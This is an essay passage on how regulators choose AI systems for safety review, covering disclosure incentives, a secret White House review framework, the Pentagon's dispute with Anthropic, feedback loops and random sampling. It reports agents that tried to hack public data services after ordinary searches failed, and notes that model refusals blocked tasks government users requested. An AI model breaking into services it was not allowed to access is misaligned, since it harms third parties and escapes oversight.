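Singling out a system is unfair if the reviewer treats similar evidence differently, for example by reviewing only one of two equally popular models that failed the same test by the same margin. It is also unfair if it burdens the developer more than the evidence justifies, or if the real reason has nothing to do with safety.

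A review can be unfair and still informative. If a regulator examined only a political opponent's models, that would be unfair even if one of them turned out to be dangerous. A review can also be fair but uninformative, as when a regulator gives every developer the same worthless test and learns nothing from the results.

### The disclosure penalty

A developer that searches its records carefully will find more faults than one that doesn't, and publishing them gives reviewers more reasons to pick it. Suppose two developers have each had ten breaches. One finds and reports nine, and the other finds and reports two. A regulator who chooses by the number of reports would review the first developer, although the second has eight breaches that nobody has dealt with.

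The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The law professor Zheng Youde (2026) writes in *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法”* ("US frontier models face safety enforcement") that the FTC plans to demand internal records and testimony from executives. The demands reportedly extend to METR, which had independently assessed incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC had not announced any violation or penalty when he wrote.

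The companies' disclosures can't fully explain the investigation, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, other developers may conclude that a regulator could later demand any outside report written about their own incidents.

General warnings can be used in the same way. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with President Trump supported the Pentagon in a court case against Anthropic by pointing to the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. Staying silent about those dangers would give a developer's opponents less to quote, but it would not make the developer's models safer.

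A developer can have a strong incentive not to look for breaches in its own records. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its old test records contain a breach, and the review that would follow a discovery would cost it 5 units. If it searches and reports what it finds, its expected cost is 1.5 units, even if the search is free. If it doesn't search, and outsiders would discover only one breach in ten, its expected cost is 0.15 units. A fine for breaches that outsiders discover first would have to exceed 45 units, nine times the cost of the review, to make searching cheaper.

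A regulator can't ignore a real breach just because the company was honest about it, but it can also ask comparable developers to search their own records in the same way. If it reviews all of them regardless of what they report, the developer in the example loses the 5 units whether or not it searches, so honesty doesn't add to its loss. Zheng also recommends clearer rules on the purposes for which authorities may use incident reports and on what stays confidential, which would make reporting less risky.

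Outside detection also reduces the advantage a developer gains by staying silent. Zheng describes an investigation by Transluce, a nonprofit research group, which found that AI agents had tried to hack public data services, including a University of New Mexico digital library, after ordinary searches failed. Transluce didn't need a developer to disclose the attempts, but it could not always tell whose agents had made them. For example, it could not confirm that the agents that targeted Library and Archives Canada were OpenAI's.

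### Secret criteria and large companies

A company that knows how a government selects models for review can run similar tests early, schedule its release around a review and avoid surprises that would delay a competitor without that knowledge. In August 2026 the White House showed its framework for reviewing frontier models to selected technology companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework.

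The advantage is probably modest so far, because the scheme is voluntary and concerns powerful models, which mostly come from large companies. A small developer whose model is nowhere near the threshold loses little by not knowing where it is. The exclusion is more serious for a developer about to publish a powerful open-weight model. That developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded, so it has a particularly good reason to want to know about a review in advance.

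The need to keep test questions secret doesn't justify showing the rest of the framework to some companies and withholding it from their competitors. If a government can safely brief several large developers on the procedure, it can probably brief small ones too.

Publishing the rules would not remove every advantage large companies have, since a published rule could favor them as easily as a secret one. Zheng reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, opposes letting leading AI companies shape requirements that only a few large firms can meet. A review that occupies ten employees, for example, takes up 0.5% of the staff at a company with 2,000 people and 20% at a company with 50.

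One way to reduce the burden on small developers is to exempt them, as California largely does through its revenue threshold, but a small company can also train a dangerous model. The government could instead pay more of the cost of reviews. This would keep the same safety standard for everyone but use up the budgets of testing bodies that are already short of money.

### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

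Officials may also single out a developer because of its country of origin or a political quarrel. Origin is a fair reason for a check when something connects it to the suspected fault. For example, China's content rules are a reason to check Chinese systems for political bias. A political quarrel is rarely connected to the suspected fault.

The best-documented recent dispute of this kind is over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label was a procurement measure that limits what the military and its contractors may use, not a finding that Claude had failed a safety test.

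The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the military had used a version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

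On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree and said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

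Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth issued formal designations under two procurement laws on 3 March. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that no US company had publicly received such a designation before. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

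In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Many software vendors could hide an unwanted function in an update. In her view, Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the Pentagon's terms. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had wrongly denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

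She had good reasons in the record to doubt that officials feared sabotage. The written risk assessment was four pages long and dated from 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The department's rules assign such assessments to its under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote this one. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". The record contained no discussion of milder measures, such as buying from another company.

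Public criticism is poor evidence of planned sabotage in any case, because a saboteur has every reason to stay quiet.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in this case is broader than the one before Lin, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". This law also covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

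Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions on Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

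The two courts gave different weight to Claude's refusals. Lin noted that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the D.C. Circuit relied on past refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them.

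At the oral argument, the judges in the majority had also pointed to traits that Claude shares with its competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas calling the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it a "fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model, so they support caution about all of them.

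Anthropic's conduct was much better evidence that Claude might refuse a military task than that the company might sabotage a system. Hegseth had said that other vendors never raised the same objections, so Anthropic did differ from its peers on refusals. A buyer may reasonably avoid a product that might not do what it needs. The Pentagon could have measured the risk of refusal by giving Claude Gov and its competitors the same military tasks and counting how often each refused.

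The label gives a safety reviewer almost no evidence about whether Claude is dangerous. The Pentagon complained that the model might do less than its users wanted, while safety reviewers mostly worry about harmful things a model might do.

The measures also imposed very different burdens. Hegseth's February order covered even contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic, which is far more than a fear of refusals could justify. The designation that survived covers the department's own systems and its contract work. That is closer to the problem the Pentagon described, although Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars.

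The majority's treatment of procedure is harder to defend. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's rehearing request, which says the majority excused procedural shortcomings because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If nothing the company said could have changed the outcome, a hearing would have been uninformative. But that is also a reason to doubt that the decision rested on evidence about Claude, because an official who relies on evidence should be able to say what would change his mind.

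The dispute is still in court. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the rehearing on 18 November. The California ruling still blocks the other designation.

The quarrel may also have affected CAISI, the government's testing centre. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. Avoiding conflicts of interest is a legitimate aim, but if political loyalty decides who runs the tests, outsiders will have less reason to trust the results.

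### Scrutiny that feeds on itself

Reviewers find faults in the systems they examine. If they use those findings to decide what to examine next, they can end up reviewing the same developers repeatedly, even if other developers' systems are just as faulty.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that tells police where to patrol. Its simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a past incident, and its colour shows the district. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour, which makes future patrols of that district more likely.

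Suppose both districts have the same crime rate. The share of patrols each receives eventually settles, but the level depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one district. If the officer instead finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually go only to the second.

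Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimates of drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area. When the model learned only from what officers found, it ended up sending every patrol there.

Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because residents can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. Suppose one district has a crime rate of 10% and the other 30%, and the model gives equal weight to residents' reports and to crimes that officers find. The first district has 25% of the crime, but by Ensign and colleagues' formula it receives about 18% of the patrols.

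AI reviewers could create the same loop by ranking developers on the number of faulty systems found. Suppose 20% of the systems from each of two developers are faulty, and a reviewer examines 45 systems from the first and 5 from the second. On average, the reviewer finds nine faulty systems from the first and one from the second. As in the denominator problem with test runs, the count makes the first developer look nine times as bad, although both have the same rate of faulty systems per review.

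Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovered incident less weight the more often police visit the district. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the incidents they find there. With this correction, the researchers' model learned the true crime rates.

AI reviews differ from police patrols in two ways that weaken the feedback loop. Developers can fix the faults that reviewers find, whereas the policing model assumes that patrols don't change crime rates. Reviewers should also know how many reviews they have done, so they can adjust for that number. But this adjustment assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If reviewers spend three months on a developer they distrust and a week on one they trust, they will find more faults at the first even if both are equally careless. Adjusting for the number of reviews won't correct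 for the extra time.

### Companies are not suspects

Regulators' general reply to these complaints is that if a fault could cause enormous harm, a government shouldn't have to wait for signs of it before looking. They add that a company under safety review is not a criminal suspect, and that nobody goes to prison because of a flag.

This is a good argument for searching without suspicion, but it applies equally to every model that could do comparable harm. Officials need a further reason to examine only one.

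The reply also depends on a review being a light burden. It is much less persuasive for an action like the suspension of Fable 5, though it is persuasive for a week of testing that customers never notice.

### Specific evidence or a neutral plan

A similar problem arose in American law over workplace inspections. In September 1975 an OSHA inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to inspect the work areas. The owner asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said that no one had, and that the business had simply come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

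In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA needed a warrant to inspect a workplace if the owner refused entry. OSHA could get one by presenting specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. Either way, it did not have to show that the workplace was probably breaking the rules. The neutral criteria might include how workers are spread across industries and how often the agency wants to inspect each kind of workplace.

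The Court was concerned that, without a warrant, inspectors in the field could decide almost freely whom to search and when. An owner can also see from a warrant what the inspector is looking for and where the search must stop. The three dissenting justices thought routine inspections were reasonable without one.

Later courts had to decide what counted as neutral. The U.S. Department of Justice described one court that accepted the random selection of a steel company and another that accepted selection based on high injury rates across a category of manufacturers.

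Courts disagreed about how much of a workplace an inspector could search after an employee complained. *OSHA Inspection Warrants* (1981) reports that some limited the inspection to the areas the employee had mentioned, while others allowed a search of the whole workplace. In 1994 a federal appeals court took the narrower view in a case where an employee at an Ohio factory had complained about faulty wiring and other hazards. According to LexPlug's *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission Case Brief*, the court held that a plan that used a complaint to trigger an inspection of the whole workplace was not neutral.

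The same approach would work well for AI. Evidence about one system would justify a review of the suspected fault, so a reported jailbreak would lead to tests of the safeguards, not a search of all the company's records. A neutral plan could justify a broader review, such as testing every new model above a certain level of ability. Criticising the government would not justify a review in either case.

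CAISI's voluntary agreements with the five major US developers already resemble a neutral plan for those companies. *Barlow's* does not settle what a government could demand from a developer that refused. The Court made an exception for industries such as liquor and firearms, whose owners enter a business that the government has long supervised closely. The United States has no comparable history of supervising general-purpose AI.

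A secret plan is difficult to accept as neutral. In a later OSHA case described by the U.S. Department of Justice, Judge Tuttle argued in dissent that courts should be able to examine the facts behind an inspection plan. He warned that a plan can look neutral even if officials did not develop or use it neutrally. His point applies strongly to a classified threshold.

### Random checks

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged systems is also a neutral plan, and it helps estimate how many faulty systems the flags miss. Suppose a regulator reviews 60 systems chosen at random from a large unflagged group and finds no serious fault. If 5% of the group were faulty, the chance of choosing 60 sound systems would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the group's fault rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean reviews gives a quick approximation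 of this upper limit, in this case 3/60, or 5%.

This assumes that the reviews would catch any fault. If they catch only half of all faults, the same clean result puts the rate below about 10%.

Finding faults in unflagged systems is also informative, because it helps a regulator estimate how many faulty systems the flags miss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are flagged, and reviews show that 20 of the 50 are faulty. The regulator also reviews 60 of the 950 unflagged systems and finds that 3, or 5%, are faulty. That suggests about 48 of the unflagged systems are faulty, so only about 30% of all the faulty systems were flagged. The estimate is rough, because 3 faults in 60 is consistent with a rate from about 1% to 14%, but the regulator could not have made it by reviewing only flagged systems.

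Random checks also break the feedback loop, because a developer's chance of selection no longer depends entirely on its record. A regulator can still send most reviewers to flagged systems, as long as every system has some chance of review and the regulator records that chance. Suppose two developers each have 100 systems, 10 of which are faulty, and the regulator reviews a random 90% of the first developer's systems and a random 10% of the second's. On average, it finds nine faulty systems from the first developer and one from the second. Dividing each count by the chance of review gives the correct total of ten for both developers.

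All of this is hard to do with frontier models because there are so few. Suppose the market has 30 that nobody has flagged. If a regulator reviews 10 at random and finds nothing, it can't rule out at the 95% level that 6 of the 30 are faulty. After 20 clean reviews, 2 of the 30 could still be faulty. Even a basic review takes weeks or months, so by the time the regulator had finished 20, developers would have replaced many of the models. Combining results from several years would have the same problem.

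The models are also not independent. If the 30 come from only six developers, those from the same developer may share training data, safeguards and mistakes.

A regulator can get a larger sample by randomly selecting sessions instead of models. If it checks 3,000 random sessions with one model and would recognise serious misbehaviour, finding none puts the rate below about 0.1% of sessions. This check would require access to private logs and protection for the people in them. It would also provide little evidence about a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared in ordinary use.
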